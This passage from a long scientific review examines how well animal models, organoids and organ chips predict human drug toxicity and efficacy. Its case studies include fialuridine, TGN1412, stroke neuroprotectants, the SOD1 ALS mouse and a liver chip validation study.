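| Toxic in animals | 96 | 128 | 224 |
| Not toxic in animals | 104 | 672 | 776 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The negative predictive value is high largely because 80% of the comparisons involved no human toxicity. A clean animal result lowers the risk of human toxicity from 20% to about 13%, while a toxic one raises it to 43%. A toxic result is therefore more informative than a clean one, even though most toxic results are false positives.

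In *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* (2026), Liu and Fan of the drug company Johnson & Johnson found the same asymmetry in a database of 7,565 drugs. They used likelihood ratios, which measure how much a test result changes the odds and do not depend on the base rate. In Monticello's data, a toxic finding in animals multiplies the odds of toxicity in people by 3 (48% divided by 16%). For most organ systems, Liu and Fan found low to moderate ratios for toxic findings and ratios close to 1 for clean ones, so a clean result hardly changed the odds.

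Narrower findings often predicted better. For conventional drugs, a shortage of certain white blood cells in animals had a ratio of 16. Rats can't vomit, but stomach inflammation in them had a ratio of about 30 for vomiting in people. A researcher who looked only for the same symptom in both species would miss that link, so existing animal data could be used to make somewhat better predictions.

The highest ratios are less trustworthy. Liu and Fan report a ratio of 3.48 billion for disturbed heart rhythm in dogs. Even one false alarm among the 7,565 drugs would keep the ratio below about 7,600, so this figure must have been calculated with no recorded false alarms. The database also counts an effect as absent if nobody reported it, and doesn't record how severe or common an effect was.

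As with other proxies, all these studies leave out the drugs that companies dropped because they looked too dangerous in animals. Companies also use animal results to choose low starting doses, which can prevent the toxicity that the animals predicted and make a useful warning look like a false alarm. Small early trials can also make a useful warning look wrong. Atkins, George and colleagues (2020), in *Pre-clinical animal models are poor predictors of human toxicities in phase 1*, found that animals did not accurately predict the toxicity of 108 cancer drugs, but they note that phase I trials are too small to reveal many of the rarer effects.

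### Fialuridine and TGN1412

In 1993, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health gave fialuridine, an antiviral drug, to 15 people with hepatitis B. Seven developed liver failure after weeks of treatment. Five died, and the other two survived with liver transplants. Mice, rats, dogs and monkeys had not shown this damage, even at much higher doses.

Fialuridine resembles a building block of DNA. It gets into the DNA of mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, and gradually stops them from working. Human mitochondria have a transporter protein that lets the drug in, but in mice and rats the equivalent protein does not reach the mitochondria, so using more rats or higher doses would have been unlikely to reveal the problem. Researchers later found that the drug caused fatal liver damage in woodchucks. Testing it in woodchucks first could have revealed the danger,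 but researchers had no reason to choose them at the time.

TGN1412 was an antibody that activated T cells, a type of immune cell, through a protein on their surface called CD28. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London became the first people to receive it, at a dose about 500 times smaller than one monkeys had tolerated. Within hours, their immune systems released large amounts of signalling proteins called cytokines and several of their organs began to fail, though all six survived.

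In people, the reaction comes mainly from memory T cells that carry CD28, but the corresponding cells in macaque monkeys have lost it. The monkeys had looked like a suitable model because the antibody could attach to CD28 in both species, but the company also needed to know which cells carried the protein. According to *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*, the disaster led the European Medicines Agency to write its first guideline on reducing risk in first-in-human trials. The agency revised it after a volunteer died in a French trial of another drug in 2016.

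Other harms depend on something laboratory animals never encounter. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, worked in both animals and people, but Ineichen and colleagues point out that the animal studies missed a severe side effect caused by a virus that rodents don't carry. In Liu and Fan's database, infections make up about 11% of the side effects reported for biological drugs in people but less than 1% of those reported in animals.

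In each case, the cause of the harm is now clear, but the animal data did not show it. Even a very capable agent could have predicted the harm only if it had known about the relevant difference between species or had run a different test, such as one on human cells.

### The dispute over inflamed mice

Researchers can also assess an animal model without waiting for drug results, by comparing how illness changes gene activity in animals and in people. Seok and colleagues (2013) did this for burns, injuries and other causes of severe inflammation, and concluded that mouse models "poorly mimic" the human diseases. Takao and Miyakawa (2015) analysed the same data but concluded that the models "greatly mimic" the human diseases (*Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*).

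The two papers differed mainly in which genes they compared. Seok and colleagues used genes that had changed significantly in patients, whether or not they had also changed in mice. Takao and Miyakawa used only genes that had changed significantly in both. Suppose 1,000 genes change significantly in patients. In mice, 300 of these also change significantly, 270 of them in the same direction as in patients, and the other 700 vary only at random. About half of those 700 will match the human direction by chance, so Seok and colleagues' method finds agreement for about 620 of the 1,000 genes, or 62%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. Takao and Miyakawa's method finds agreement for 270 of 300, or 90%.

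A drug researcher would usually want to know how often a change seen in mice also occurs in people. Measuring that requires including genes that change only in mice, and both methods leave them out. Seok's comparison is closer to a sensitivity, meaning the share of changes in people that also occur in mice. Takao and Miyakawa's method excludes most of the possible disagreements before comparing the two species.

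Weidner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research using gene set enrichment*, blamed the contradiction on subjective filtering of genes. They proposed testing whether groups of related genes shift together, which avoids choosing a cut-off for each gene. They concluded that the data could support comparisons with people for some, but not all, of the mouse models.

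In *Evidence-Based Translation for the Genomic Responses of Murine Models for the Study*, Seok (2015) later improved the predictions from mice by using earlier experiments to identify gene responses that tend not to carry over to people and giving them less weight. This raised the overall agreement with human responses by up to 56%, which is some evidence that better analysis can improve predictions from the same animals. But gene activity is itself a proxy, and the result does not show that a drug that saves inflamed mice would save patients.

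### The ovariectomised rat

One of the more successful animal models is the rat with its ovaries removed, which researchers use to test osteoporosis drugs. After menopause, women produce much less oestrogen, a hormone that restrains the cells that break down bone. Removing a rat's ovaries also lowers its oestrogen, and it loses bone in its spine and limbs because breakdown outpaces formation. Oestrogen, alendronate, raloxifene and teriparatide all protect or rebuild bone in these rats, and all have reduced fractures in large randomised trials in women. A list of successes can't give a positive predictive value, but these drugs work in several different ways, so the agreement between rats and women is unlikely to be luck.

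The model works because the rat loses bone for the same reason as the patient, and the drugs act on bone cells that behave similarly in both species. Researchers can also test how much force it takes to break the rat's bones, which is close to the outcome that matters in patients, fracture. This matters because denser bone isn't always stronger. In a large trial, fluoride made women's spines denser but did not significantly reduce spinal fractures.

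Rats renew the dense outer layer of their bones much less than people do, so the FDA has asked companies to test osteoporosis drugs in a larger animal as well as in rats. Rats were also a poor guide to the safety of the osteoporosis drug teriparatide. Many developed bone cancer when they received high doses for most of their lives, so the drug carried a prominent cancer warning in the United States from 2002. The FDA removed it in 2020, after years of monitoring found no increase in bone cancer among patients.

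## Why did treatments that protected animals fail in stroke and ALS?

Many treatments for stroke and for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, have worked in animals and failed in people. Researchers give three main explanations. Careless experiments may have made useless treatments look good. The animals' illness may differ from the human one in a way that affects whether the drug works. The human trials may also have used a drug under conditions where nobody had shown it to work, such as giving it hours later than the animals received it.

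### The stroke model and NXY-059

In most strokes, a clot blocks an artery in the brain. Cells that lose nearly all their blood supply die within minutes. In the surrounding region, called the penumbra, cells get enough blood to survive for a while but too little to work. A neuroprotective drug is supposed to keep these cells alive, for example by blocking toxic signals between neurons or by trapping free radicals, reactive molecules that damage cells.

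To test such a drug, researchers usually block a rat's or mouse's brain artery with a thin filament, which they often remove after about an hour. They give the drug and, one to three days later, measure the volume of dead tissue, called the infarct. Gao, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Brain cytoprotection in acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era* that early studies often used young, healthy male rodents, while patients are frequently older and have high blood pressure or diabetes. Human trials also measure a different outcome, usually disability after 90 days on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Two infarcts of the same size can cause very different disabilities, depending on where they are in the brain.

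O'Collins, Macleod and colleagues (2006), in *1,026 Experimental Treatments in Acute Stroke*, searched about 3,500 papers for treatments that researchers had tried. They found 912 tested only in animals or cells, 97 tested in both animals and patients, and 17 tested only in patients. Of the results from animals with a blocked brain artery, 62% were positive, 34% showed no difference and 4% showed harm. These results contradict the first half of a common saying in the field, that everything works in animals and nothing works in people.

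The drugs that reached patients had not done clearly better in animals than drugs tested only in the laboratory. They reduced infarcts by an average of 31%, against 24% for the others, and chance could explain the difference. For about half of the 114 treatments tried in patients, the first report of human use came before the first report of a test in animals with a blocked artery, so we can learn little about the animal model from any failures among them.

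NXY-059, which traps free radicals, is a fairer test because its developers had extensive animal data before the main trials. It reduced infarcts in rodents by about 43% and, according to *Neuroprotection for Stroke*, also protected marmosets. In the SAINT I trial, 1,722 patients received a 72-hour infusion of NXY-059 or a placebo, starting within six hours of their stroke. The treated patients had slightly less disability at 90 days (odds ratio 1.20, where 1 means no effect; p = 0.038). By chance alone, about one in 40 ineffective drugs would show a statistically significant benefit.

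The sponsor then ran SAINT II, a trial of the same design with 3,306 patients. *NXY-059 for the treatment of acute ischemic stroke* (2007) reports that disability at 90 days was the same in both groups. When researchers pooled the two trials, the odds ratio was 1.02.

### Careless experiments

In *Evidence for the Efficacy of NXY-059 in Experimental Focal Cerebral Ischaemia*, Malcolm Macleod and colleagues re-examined the animal data and looked for three safeguards. Randomisation stops researchers from giving the drug to the healthier animals. Concealment keeps the surgeon from knowing which group the next animal will join, since a surgeon who knew might cause milder strokes in the treated group. Blinding keeps whoever measures the infarct from knowing which animals got the drug. Only two of the nine publications on NXY-059 reported all three safeguards, and the publications that didn't report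 them found substantially larger benefits.

*Prof Benchie and Dr Athena* describes a review of 290 emergency medicine conference abstracts that shows how large this kind of bias might be. Studies without randomisation had 3.4 times the odds of reporting a significant result, and studies without blinding had 3.2 times the odds. For studies with neither, the odds were 5.2 times those of studies with both. Laboratories that skip randomisation may be careless in other ways too, so these ratios don't isolate the effect of either safeguard.

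Researchers also leave disappointing results unpublished. *Publication Bias in Reports of Animal Stroke Studies Leads to Major Overstatement* (Sena, van der Worp and colleagues, 2010) analysed 1,359 experiments on 16 stroke treatments, involving almost 20,000 animals. Only 2% of the publications reported no significant effect on infarct volume. Imprecise experiments should scatter evenly around the true average, so if few fall on the low side, researchers probably ran others and didn't publish them. Sena and colleagues used a method called trim-and-fill, which adds the likely missing results and recalculates the average.

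The method added 214 presumed missing experiments, which lowered the average reduction in infarct volume from 31.3% to 23.8%. The published average was therefore almost a third too high. For oestrogens, the published average was more than twice the corrected one (26.7% against 11.9%). The method found no missing experiments for NXY-059, but it can easily miss bias when there are only nine publications. A separate review found four unpublished experiments on the drug, two of which showed no effect.

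An agent that learned about stroke drugs from published papers would inherit these biases. It could correct the overall average as Sena and colleagues did, but they don't consider the correction reliable for any single treatment. The average benefit is still sizeable after the correction, so unpublished results explain only part of why the drugs failed in people.

The size of the benefit in animals also did not show which treatments would work in patients. The clot-dissolving drug tPA, which helps patients, ranked 14th of the 16 treatments, with an average reduction of 22.5%. NXY-059 ranked second, with 43.8%. Other clot-dissolving drugs came first, so the way researchers ran the experiments may have affected these averages as much as the treatments did.

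### Stricter experiments

In 1999, the Stroke Therapy Academic Industry Roundtable (STAIR) published standards for deciding when a treatment was ready for patients. STAIR recommended that researchers test several doses and several delays between stroke and treatment, measure the animals' behaviour as well as their infarcts, and repeat the results in other laboratories and species. An update in 2009 put more emphasis on randomisation, blinding and using enough animals, and on testing females, old animals and animals with other illnesses.

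*Neuroprotection for Stroke* describes NXY-059 as having met all the STAIR criteria, even though most publications on the drug didn't report the basic safeguards. A drug can meet such a checklist across all its studies combined even when most of them are weak.

The quality of animal stroke studies has improved, but unevenly. *Standards and pitfalls of focal ischemia models in spontaneously hypertensive rats* gave 58 drug experiments a median quality score of 5 out of 9, compared with 3.5 for an earlier sample scored on similar criteria. But *Preclinical systematic review of CCR5 antagonists*, a 2025 review of one newer class of drug, found only five eligible studies. All five used only male animals, and none used animals with high blood pressure or diabetes.

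The Stroke Preclinical Assessment Network (SPAN), funded by the US National Institutes of Health, ran its animal experiments almost like a clinical trial. Six laboratories enrolled 2,615 rodents to test six treatments, according to *Methods for randomized, blinded, controlled evaluation of putative disease interventions* (Lamb, Nagarkatti and colleagues, 2026). The animals were young mice, old mice, obese mice with high blood sugar, young rats and rats with high blood pressure, with equal numbers of males and females. A separate centre randomised the animals, packed the drugs in identical vials and sent videos and brain scans to blinded assessors.

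The main outcome was performance on the corner test four weeks after the stroke. A rodent walks into a corner and has to turn round, and one with damage on one side of the brain tends to turn the same way each time. The researchers reviewed the results in four stages and dropped treatments that looked futile. All six passed the first stage, which used only young, healthy mice. Three failed after the second and two after the third, by which time the researchers had added old, obese and hypertensive animals. Only uric acid, an antioxidant, passed every stage. The other five may have failed because the later animals were less healthy, but the researchers also had more data by then.

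*Evolving Clinical–Translational Investigations of Cerebroprotection in Ischemic Stroke* lists the other five treatments as fasudil, fingolimod, tocilizumab, veliparib and remote ischaemic conditioning, in which a cuff repeatedly cuts off blood flow to a limb. Gao and colleagues report human results for four of the six.

| Treatment | SPAN | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Uric acid | Passed | No significant benefit in URICO-ICTUS, where patients also received a clot-dissolving drug |
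| Remote conditioning | Dropped | Benefit in RICAMIS (1,893 patients), none in RESIST (1,500), no consistent benefit across 22 trials |
| Tocilizumab | Dropped | Less infarct growth after three days in IRIS (108 patients), long-term benefit unknown |
| Fingolimod | Dropped | Favourable results in two studies with fewer than 50 patients each |

So far, the human results give little support to SPAN's findings, though most are too weak to count heavily against them either. According to *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials*, researchers are planning another trial of uric acid, in US patients who have their clots removed, partly because of SPAN and partly because 45 such patients in URICO-ICTUS seemed to benefit. *Key design elements of successful acute ischemic stroke treatment trials* cautions that no later stroke trial had confirmed a promising result from a subgroup or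 a secondary outcome.

Two strict animal trials have also disagreed. In *Multicenter Translational Trial of Remote Ischemic Conditioning in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, seven laboratories tested remote conditioning in 164 rodents, with randomisation and blinded assessment. After two days, 55% of treated animals had a good outcome, compared with 36% of controls. SPAN waited four weeks to assess its animals, so a benefit that fades might explain the disagreement. *Multicentre translational Trial of Remote Ischaemic Conditioning in Acute Ischaemic Stroke* describes a more encouraging case, in which a multi-laboratory trial of the antibody natalizumab in mice gave results remarkably similar to those of a human trial running at about the same time. In people, natalizumab did not slow infarct growth, and a second human trial found no benefit.

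### Trials that did not match the animal test

In many animal experiments, researchers gave the drug within minutes of blocking the artery, or even before. Patients in the SAINT trials could get it as late as six hours after their symptoms began, by which time much of the penumbra may have died. The FAST-MAG trial tested earlier treatment. Paramedics gave magnesium sulfate or a placebo to 1,700 people with suspected strokes, typically about 45 minutes after the first symptoms. Patients given magnesium were no less disabled at 90 days than those given the placebo. Delay can't be the whole explanation for that drug's failure, though a more potent drug might still work if given early.

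Another mismatch was blood flow. Researchers often restored it in animals by pulling out the filament, but for decades doctors could not reliably restore it in patients. Doctors can now do so by passing a catheter into the brain and removing the clot (thrombectomy), which lets researchers repeat the animal experiment more closely in people.

Nerinetide was the leading candidate. A stroke can over-activate a type of receptor on neurons, which then sends a toxic signal into the cell through a protein called PSD-95. Nerinetide interrupts that signal without stopping the receptor's normal work. In the ESCAPE-NA1 trial, 1,105 patients received nerinetide or a placebo around the time of clot removal. After 90 days, 61.4% of the nerinetide group and 59.2% of the placebo group could live independently, a difference that was not statistically significant.

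Patients who hadn't also received alteplase, the standard form of tPA, did seem to benefit. This was plausible because alteplase activates an enzyme that breaks nerinetide down. In animals, researchers could preserve the protection by changing the order of the two drugs. The ESCAPE-NEXT trial therefore tested nerinetide in 850 patients who had not received a clot-dissolving drug. About 45% of the nerinetide group and 46% of the placebo group could live independently at 90 days, so the expected benefit did not appear.

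In a third trial, FRONTIER, paramedics gave nerinetide or a placebo within three hours of the first symptoms, and 57% of patients on nerinetide had a good outcome, compared with 58% on placebo. Researchers later combined data on 690 patients from the three trials who had been treated early and had their blood flow restored. In this group, the odds ratio for a good outcome with nerinetide was 1.48. Gao and colleagues regard this result as a hypothesis to test in a new trial. That seems right, because researchers chose this group after seeing the results, as they had with the group that ESCAPE-NEXT tested.

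Trials of other treatments given with clot removal have had mixed results. Nelonemdaz, which dampens the toxic signal and traps free radicals, did not help the 496 Korean patients in the RODIN trial. In TASTE-2, 55.0% of Chinese patients given edaravone dexborneol before clot removal could live independently at 90 days, against 49.6% on placebo, and the difference was barely statistically significant. In OPENS-2, 282 patients received pure oxygen or a low-flow sham treatment for four hours around the procedure, and those given pure oxygen had less disability.

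Minocycline, an antibiotic that also reduces inflammation, was among the 16 treatments in Sena's analysis. In a Chinese trial of 1,724 patients, 52.6% of those who took it recovered with little or no disability, compared with 47.4% on placebo. This result suggests that not every neuroprotective treatment has failed in people. But the positive trials all took place in China, and nobody has confirmed their results elsewhere. The 2026 American stroke guideline still doesn't recommend routine neuroprotective treatment to improve recovery.

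### Differences in biology

Even a carefully designed trial would fail if the damage a drug prevents in rodents hardly occurs in patients. Schmidt-Pogoda, Bonberg and Werring (2024) compared how infarcts grow in rodents and patients after blood flow returns. Rodent infarcts kept growing substantially, and neuroprotective drugs worked by limiting this growth. In patients, median growth was only 2% after successful clot removal. It was 148% when the artery stayed blocked, but a drug in the bloodstream has trouble reaching tissue that gets little blood.

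If this is right, SPAN's stricter methods would not have solved the problem, because every SPAN experiment blocked an artery for an hour and then restored the flow. But the patient data came from existing records, and some patients could have had much more growth than the median of 2%. Gao and colleagues cite an analysis in which about 30% of patients still had poor blood flow in the brain tissue after successful clot removal, and these patients benefited less from the procedure. In IRIS, tocilizumab also reduced infarct growth after clot removal, so at least some patients had growth to prevent. A drug might therefore work in some of these patients, but a trial that enrolled everyone would find little benefit.

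The clot-dissolving drug tPA did work in both animals and people. *Resveratrol and Curcumin in Stroke Therapy* points out that studies in animals with real clots correctly showed that tPA improves recovery, can cause bleeding and works less well the longer treatment is delayed. The results probably carried over because tPA has a simpler task than a neuroprotective drug. It has to dissolve a clot and restore blood flow, which rescues brain tissue in much the same way in rats and people. A neuroprotective drug has to interrupt a chain of events inside cells that may unfold differently in the two species.

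However, according to *Are researchers moving away from animal models*, doctors tried tPA in stroke because clot-dissolving drugs had worked for heart attacks, and animal studies mainly helped to set the dose. tPA therefore shows that a treatment that works in people can also work in the animal model, but not that researchers could have used the model to pick it out from hundreds of others.

*Resveratrol and Curcumin in Stroke Therapy* also counts statins as a success because they shrank infarcts in animals and prevented further strokes in patients, but these are different outcomes. In a Japanese trial, patients who started a statin within 24 hours of a stroke had the same level of disability at 90 days as those who started on the seventh day.

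### The SOD1 mouse

ALS usually kills people within a few years of their first symptoms. Mutations in the SOD1 gene cause about 2% of cases. Researchers have mostly tested drugs on the SOD1-G93A mouse, which carries many copies of a mutated human SOD1 gene. The mouse becomes paralysed and dies at about four or five months old, so a survival experiment takes months instead of years.

By the mid-2000s, laboratories had reported that many drugs lengthened these mice's lives, but almost none of those drugs had helped patients. Scott and colleagues (2008), at the ALS Therapy Development Institute, retested more than 70 drugs in about 18,000 mice under strict conditions. None significantly lengthened survival, not even the several with published benefits. They concluded that most of the published benefits were probably due to random variation.

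Much of that variation comes from the mice themselves. Mice with more copies of the mutated gene fall ill sooner, and some lose copies as they breed. If a few mice with fewer copies end up in the treated group, the drug will seem to prolong life. Laboratories can prevent this by counting the copies. *Time Course of Alterations in Adult Spinal Motoneuron Properties*, for example, excluded mice whose count fell below a cut-off. Females also tend to live longer than males, and some mice die of causes unrelated to ALS.

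Litters cause a less obvious problem. Suppose survival has a standard deviation of 10 days, and half of the variance is between litters. A researcher gives a useless drug to ten mice from two litters and compares them with ten mice from two other litters. If the researcher treats the mice as unrelated, a difference of about nine days will look significant. But each group contains only two independent litters, so a difference that large will occur by chance roughly a quarter of the time instead of the intended 5%. Splitting every litter between the two groups removes most of the problem.

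*S[+] Apomorphine is a CNS penetrating activator of the Nrf2-ARE pathway* split litters in this way, and calculated that it needed 13 to 15 mice per group to detect a 10% difference in survival. *Experimental Design and Data Analysis Issues Contribute to Inconsistent Results* examined 105 ALS papers, and 99 of them reported no such calculation. All but five reported a significant result on a major outcome. The same paper showed that, in a single set of mouse data, one type of nerve connection could appear enlarged, unchanged or shrunken, depending on how researchers sampled and analysed the data.

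Several laboratories had reported that minocycline prolonged the lives of SOD1 mice, and researchers then gave it or a placebo to 412 people with ALS for nine months. Those who took minocycline deteriorated about 25% faster than those who took the placebo. When Scott and colleagues retested minocycline in mice, they found no benefit there either. Creatine, celecoxib and ceftriaxone also had published benefits in mice, but they failed in trials with patients and had no effect when Scott and colleagues retested them in mice.

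These failures are strong evidence of careless experiments, but they don't show much about whether the mouse has the right biology. If a drug never worked in the mouse, even a perfect model would have predicted its failure in people. Riluzole is more informative because it modestly prolongs life in people with ALS but did not significantly lengthen survival in Scott and colleagues' mice. The drug may not benefit the mice as it does people, although the benefit could also have been too small to detect.

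*Lack of Effect of Methylene Blue in the SOD1 G93A Mouse Model* (2011) argues that chance and selective publication probably can't explain every failed drug. It suggests that the mouse may be a good model of ALS caused by SOD1 mutations but not of other forms of ALS. This is plausible because patients with SOD1 mutations generally don't have the abnormal clumps of the protein TDP-43 found in the nerve cells of nearly all other ALS patients.

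### Tofersen

Tofersen is a test of that suggestion because it acts on the same gene that makes the mice ill. It is a short strand of modified genetic material that doctors inject into the fluid around the spinal cord, where it destroys the instructions for making SOD1 protein. Drugs of this kind extended the lives of SOD1 mice by almost 40 days and of SOD1 rats by more than 50, much more than most earlier drugs had seemed to.

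The main human trial, VALOR, enrolled 108 people with SOD1 mutations. After 28 weeks, patients on tofersen whose disease was progressing quickly had lost 1.2 points less on a 48-point scale of daily functioning than similar patients on placebo. The difference was not statistically significant, so the trial failed on its main outcome. But tofersen lowered SOD1 protein in the spinal fluid and reduced neurofilament light in the blood by more than half. Neurofilament is a structural protein in nerve fibres that leaks out when they are damaged, so the fall suggested that fewer nerve fibres were dying.

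In April 2023, the FDA granted tofersen accelerated approval based on neurofilament, which it accepted as a surrogate reasonably likely to predict benefit. European regulators approved the drug in 2024. Over a year, patients who took tofersen from the start lost 6.0 points, while those who switched to it from placebo after 28 weeks lost 9.5. The difference favours early treatment, but by then all the patients knew they were taking the drug, which could have affected the scores.

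Tofersen is therefore moderate evidence that the mouse can predict well for patients whose disease has the same cause, but no evidence that it can for the other 98% of patients. The weak result in VALOR may also reflect timing, since researchers often treat SOD1 mice before they show symptoms, while the patients in VALOR already had muscle weakness. Biogen, which makes tofersen, designed the ATLAS trial to treat people who have a SOD1 mutation and rising neurofilament but no symptoms yet.

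## Do organ chips and organoids predict drug effects better than animals?

Drug tests in rats and mice can give misleading results, partly because rodent cells respond differently from human ones. Organoids and organ chips avoid this problem by using human cells, but each reproduces only a small part of the body. In the best-known study, a liver chip identified as toxic most of a set of drugs that had harmed patients after passing animal tests. This result is good evidence that chips can add to animal tests, but much weaker evidence that they can replace them.

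### What organoids and chips contain

To grow an organoid, researchers usually start with stem cells, often skin or blood cells reprogrammed to behave like the cells of an early embryo. They add chemical signals that steer the cells towards one organ, and the cells arrange themselves into a tiny three-dimensional tissue. Liver organoids produce albumin, a protein that the liver releases into the blood, and enzymes that break down drugs, according to *Organ-on-a-chip meets artificial intelligence in drug evaluation*.

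Researchers place each type of cell in an organ chip themselves. Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues (2022), in *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*, describe the liver chip that the US company Emulate sells. The chip is made of a clear, flexible polymer and has two narrow channels separated by a porous membrane. The upper channel holds hepatocytes, the cells that perform most of the liver's functions. The lower one holds cells that line the liver's blood vessels, along with some of its resident immune cells and scar-forming cells. Liquid flows through the channels, delivering the drug and carrying away proteins that researchers can measure. The polymer absorbs some drugs, which can make them look safer than they are.

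The hepatocytes in this chip come from donated livers, so they are mature, but such cells gradually stop working outside the body. Researchers can grow a larger supply from stem cells, but those hepatocytes tend to be immature. Lim, Kato and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility and Robustness of a Liver Microphysiological System PhysioMimix LC12*, found that hepatocytes grown from stem cells performed worse than donated ones in a competing liver chip. Even the donated cells worked well for only 10 to 14 days, which is too short to show what a drug does over months of treatment.

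Organoids usually have no blood vessels, and most organoids and simple chips lack circulating immune cells. Some drugs injure the liver by provoking those cells. In *Assessing immune hepatotoxicity of troglitazone with a versatile liver-immune-microphysiological-system*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2024) added immune cells to a liver chip to reproduce the full injury from troglitazone, a diabetes drug. A single-organ chip also can't show a drug harming one organ through its effects on another, so some researchers connect several chips.

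### The liver chip study

Ewart and colleagues tested 27 drugs on 870 chips in 20 weeks. The staff who dosed the chips and measured the damage did not know which drug was which. Most of the team worked for Emulate, and Scannell was a co-author.

The IQ consortium, a group of drug companies, had published a list of drugs for testing liver models. It includes seven pairs of chemically similar drugs, in which one drug harms patients' livers and the other harms them much less or not at all. Ewart and colleagues tested all seven pairs, four other toxic drugs from the list and a substitute for a listed drug they couldn't buy. They left out pemoline because it harms the liver through an immune reaction that the chip might not reproduce. They then added eight drugs that had injured patients' livers after passing animal tests. Of the 27 drugs, they counted 22 as toxic to the liver and 5 as safe.

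For each drug, the researchers found the lowest concentration that made the hepatocytes produce much less albumin, release more of the enzyme ALT or look damaged. They divided that concentration by the drug's peak concentration in patients' blood, so a ratio of 10 means damage began at ten times that peak. They called a drug toxic if its ratio was below a cut-off.

They first used a cut-off of 50, which earlier researchers had used for spheroids, simple balls of liver cells. They then corrected the ratios for the share of each drug that binds to proteins, because only unbound drug can act on cells, and raised the cut-off to 375. They chose 375 because it caught as many toxic drugs as possible without flagging any safe ones. The published sensitivity of 87% and specificity of 100% come from this second analysis and cover only the 18 drugs that the team tested on cells from two donors. The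 95% confidence intervals below are based on the number of drugs in each class.

| Analysis | Toxic drugs detected | Sensitivity (interval) | Safe drugs passed | Specificity (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two donors, cut-off 375 | 13 of 15 | 87% (60–98%) | 3 of 3 | 100% (29–100%) |
| Two donors, cut-off 50 | 12 of 15 | 80% (52–96%) | 3 of 3 | 100% (29–100%) |
| One donor, cut-off 375 | 17 of 22 | 77% (55–92%) | 5 of 5 | 100% (48–100%) |

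The specificity is especially uncertain because only three safe drugs were tested. A chip that wrongly flagged one safe drug in five would still correctly clear all three about half the time. Specificity affects how likely a drug that is toxic on the chip is to harm people. Ewart and colleagues put that probability at about 87%, but 87% is the chip's sensitivity, the share of harmful drugs it flags. The probability they describe is its positive predictive value. If 100 of 1,000 drugs harm the liver, a chip with 87% sensitivity and 80% specificity would flag 87 harmful drugs and 180 safe ones, so only about a third of its warnings would be right. With 100% specificity, all of them would be right.

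New drugs would also be a harder test. The researchers knew which drugs were toxic when they chose the cut-off of 375, so it may fit these 18 drugs better than others. They also knew the concentration each drug reaches in patients' blood. For a drug nobody has taken, they would have to estimate that concentration, and an estimate three times too low would make the ratio three times too high.

The study didn't test whether the chip outperforms animal models, although *Developments and Applications of Liver-on-a-Chip Technology* says it does. Every toxic drug in the study had done well enough in animals to reach human trials, so animal tests would score badly on this set however good they are in general. The set contains no drugs that companies dropped because of toxicity in animals, so it can't show how many of those the chip would have missed. It does suggest roughly how many harmful drugs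 a chip would catch if companies used it in addition to animal tests, and even 80% is a good result for that purpose.

The comparison with spheroids has a similar flaw. Spheroids detected only 8 of the 19 toxic drugs for which there were data, or 42%. But those 19 include the eight drugs that the team added, and earlier studies had already shown that spheroids miss all eight. With a cut-off of 50 for both models, spheroids detected 8 of the other 11 drugs and the chip detected 10.

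The results for the seven pairs are more convincing, because they don't depend on a cut-off. Ewart and colleagues report that the chip identified the more harmful drug in every pair. One pair is doubtful, because the safer drug, levofloxacin, did not dissolve well enough to test at the concentrations where its partner caused damage in two of the three donors. The chip ranked the other six pairs correctly, which would happen by chance only one time in 64. But spheroids, a simpler model, also ranked the drugs correctly in all four pairs where the data allow a clear comparison, so they may be good enough for ranking drugs this way.

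Even an excellent liver chip would prevent only a small share of failures. Ewart and colleagues cite an estimate that liver injury causes 13% of safety-related failures in human trials, so a chip that caught 87% of these cases would prevent about 11% of safety-related failures. They value this at $3 billion a year for the industry, but they don't seem to account for good drugs that the chip might wrongly reject.

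### Tests in other laboratories

Lim and colleagues note that independent testing of liver chips has been limited. Their group at Texas A&M University has done some of this testing with scientists from drug companies and the US government. In *Comparative Analysis of Species-Specific Hepatocyte Function and Drug Effects* (Negi, Sakolish and colleagues, 2025), the group compared human, monkey, rat and dog hepatocytes in the PhysioMimix chip and in ordinary flat dishes.

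On day 4, human cells produced about three times as much albumin in the chip as in flat dishes. Cells from the same human donor behaved almost exactly as they had in the group's earlier work, so the group could reproduce its own results. But many cells came loose, and the share of the area inside the chip's channels covered by human cells fell from 82% on day 4 to 57% on day 14. Results from the chip also generally varied more between experiments than results from flat dishes. One controller can run only 72 samples at once, and the researchers calculated that they would need four to seven replicates to detect some changes in human cells, so testing many drugs at many doses would be slow.

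Negi and colleagues tested three drugs known to damage the liver, including fialuridine. The differences they found between species broadly matched what the drugs do in live animals and in people. This is encouraging, but three drugs are too few to estimate sensitivity, and the group still calls for comparisons between laboratories. The study used a different chip and mostly different drugs from the Emulate study, so it does not replicate that result.

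### Predicting benefit

Researchers can test for harm on healthy tissue, but to test for benefit they have to reproduce a disease. This can work when the disease appears in a single type of cell, as it did when Vertex used patients' cells to develop its cystic fibrosis drugs. Diseases that involve several organs or take years to develop are much harder to reproduce.

The trade publication R&D World describes what may be the first case of a company relying on a chip alone for evidence of a drug's benefit. In 2021, Sanofi applied to test the antibody sutimlimab against a rare nerve disease. It had run no animal studies of efficacy and instead submitted results from a chip built by the company Hesperos. The FDA allowed the trial to start, accepting that the drug was worth testing but not that the chip's prediction was right. The chip replaced only an animal study, so the drug still had to go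 through a slow trial in patients.

For a fair test of chips, researchers would need to record predictions for dozens of new drugs before their phase II trials and publish those predictions alongside the trial results. Each study described above either used drugs whose effects researchers already knew or followed a single drug.

### Validation for a particular use

Regulators judge a new test by its "context of use", the decision it will inform, because a test might be good enough for one decision and not for another. Ewart and colleagues suggest using their chip when a company is choosing among three to five similar compounds. A mistake at that stage does little harm, because the company has other compounds and will still test its choice in animals. If the company used the same chip in place of the last safety test before a human trial, a missed toxicity could kill volunteers.

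Warren Casey, a scientist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), told a workshop in 2025 that validation can still take "six to 10 years". According to R&D World, he also said that developers had spent millions of dollars on tests that nobody used, because they had not first found out what regulators would accept.

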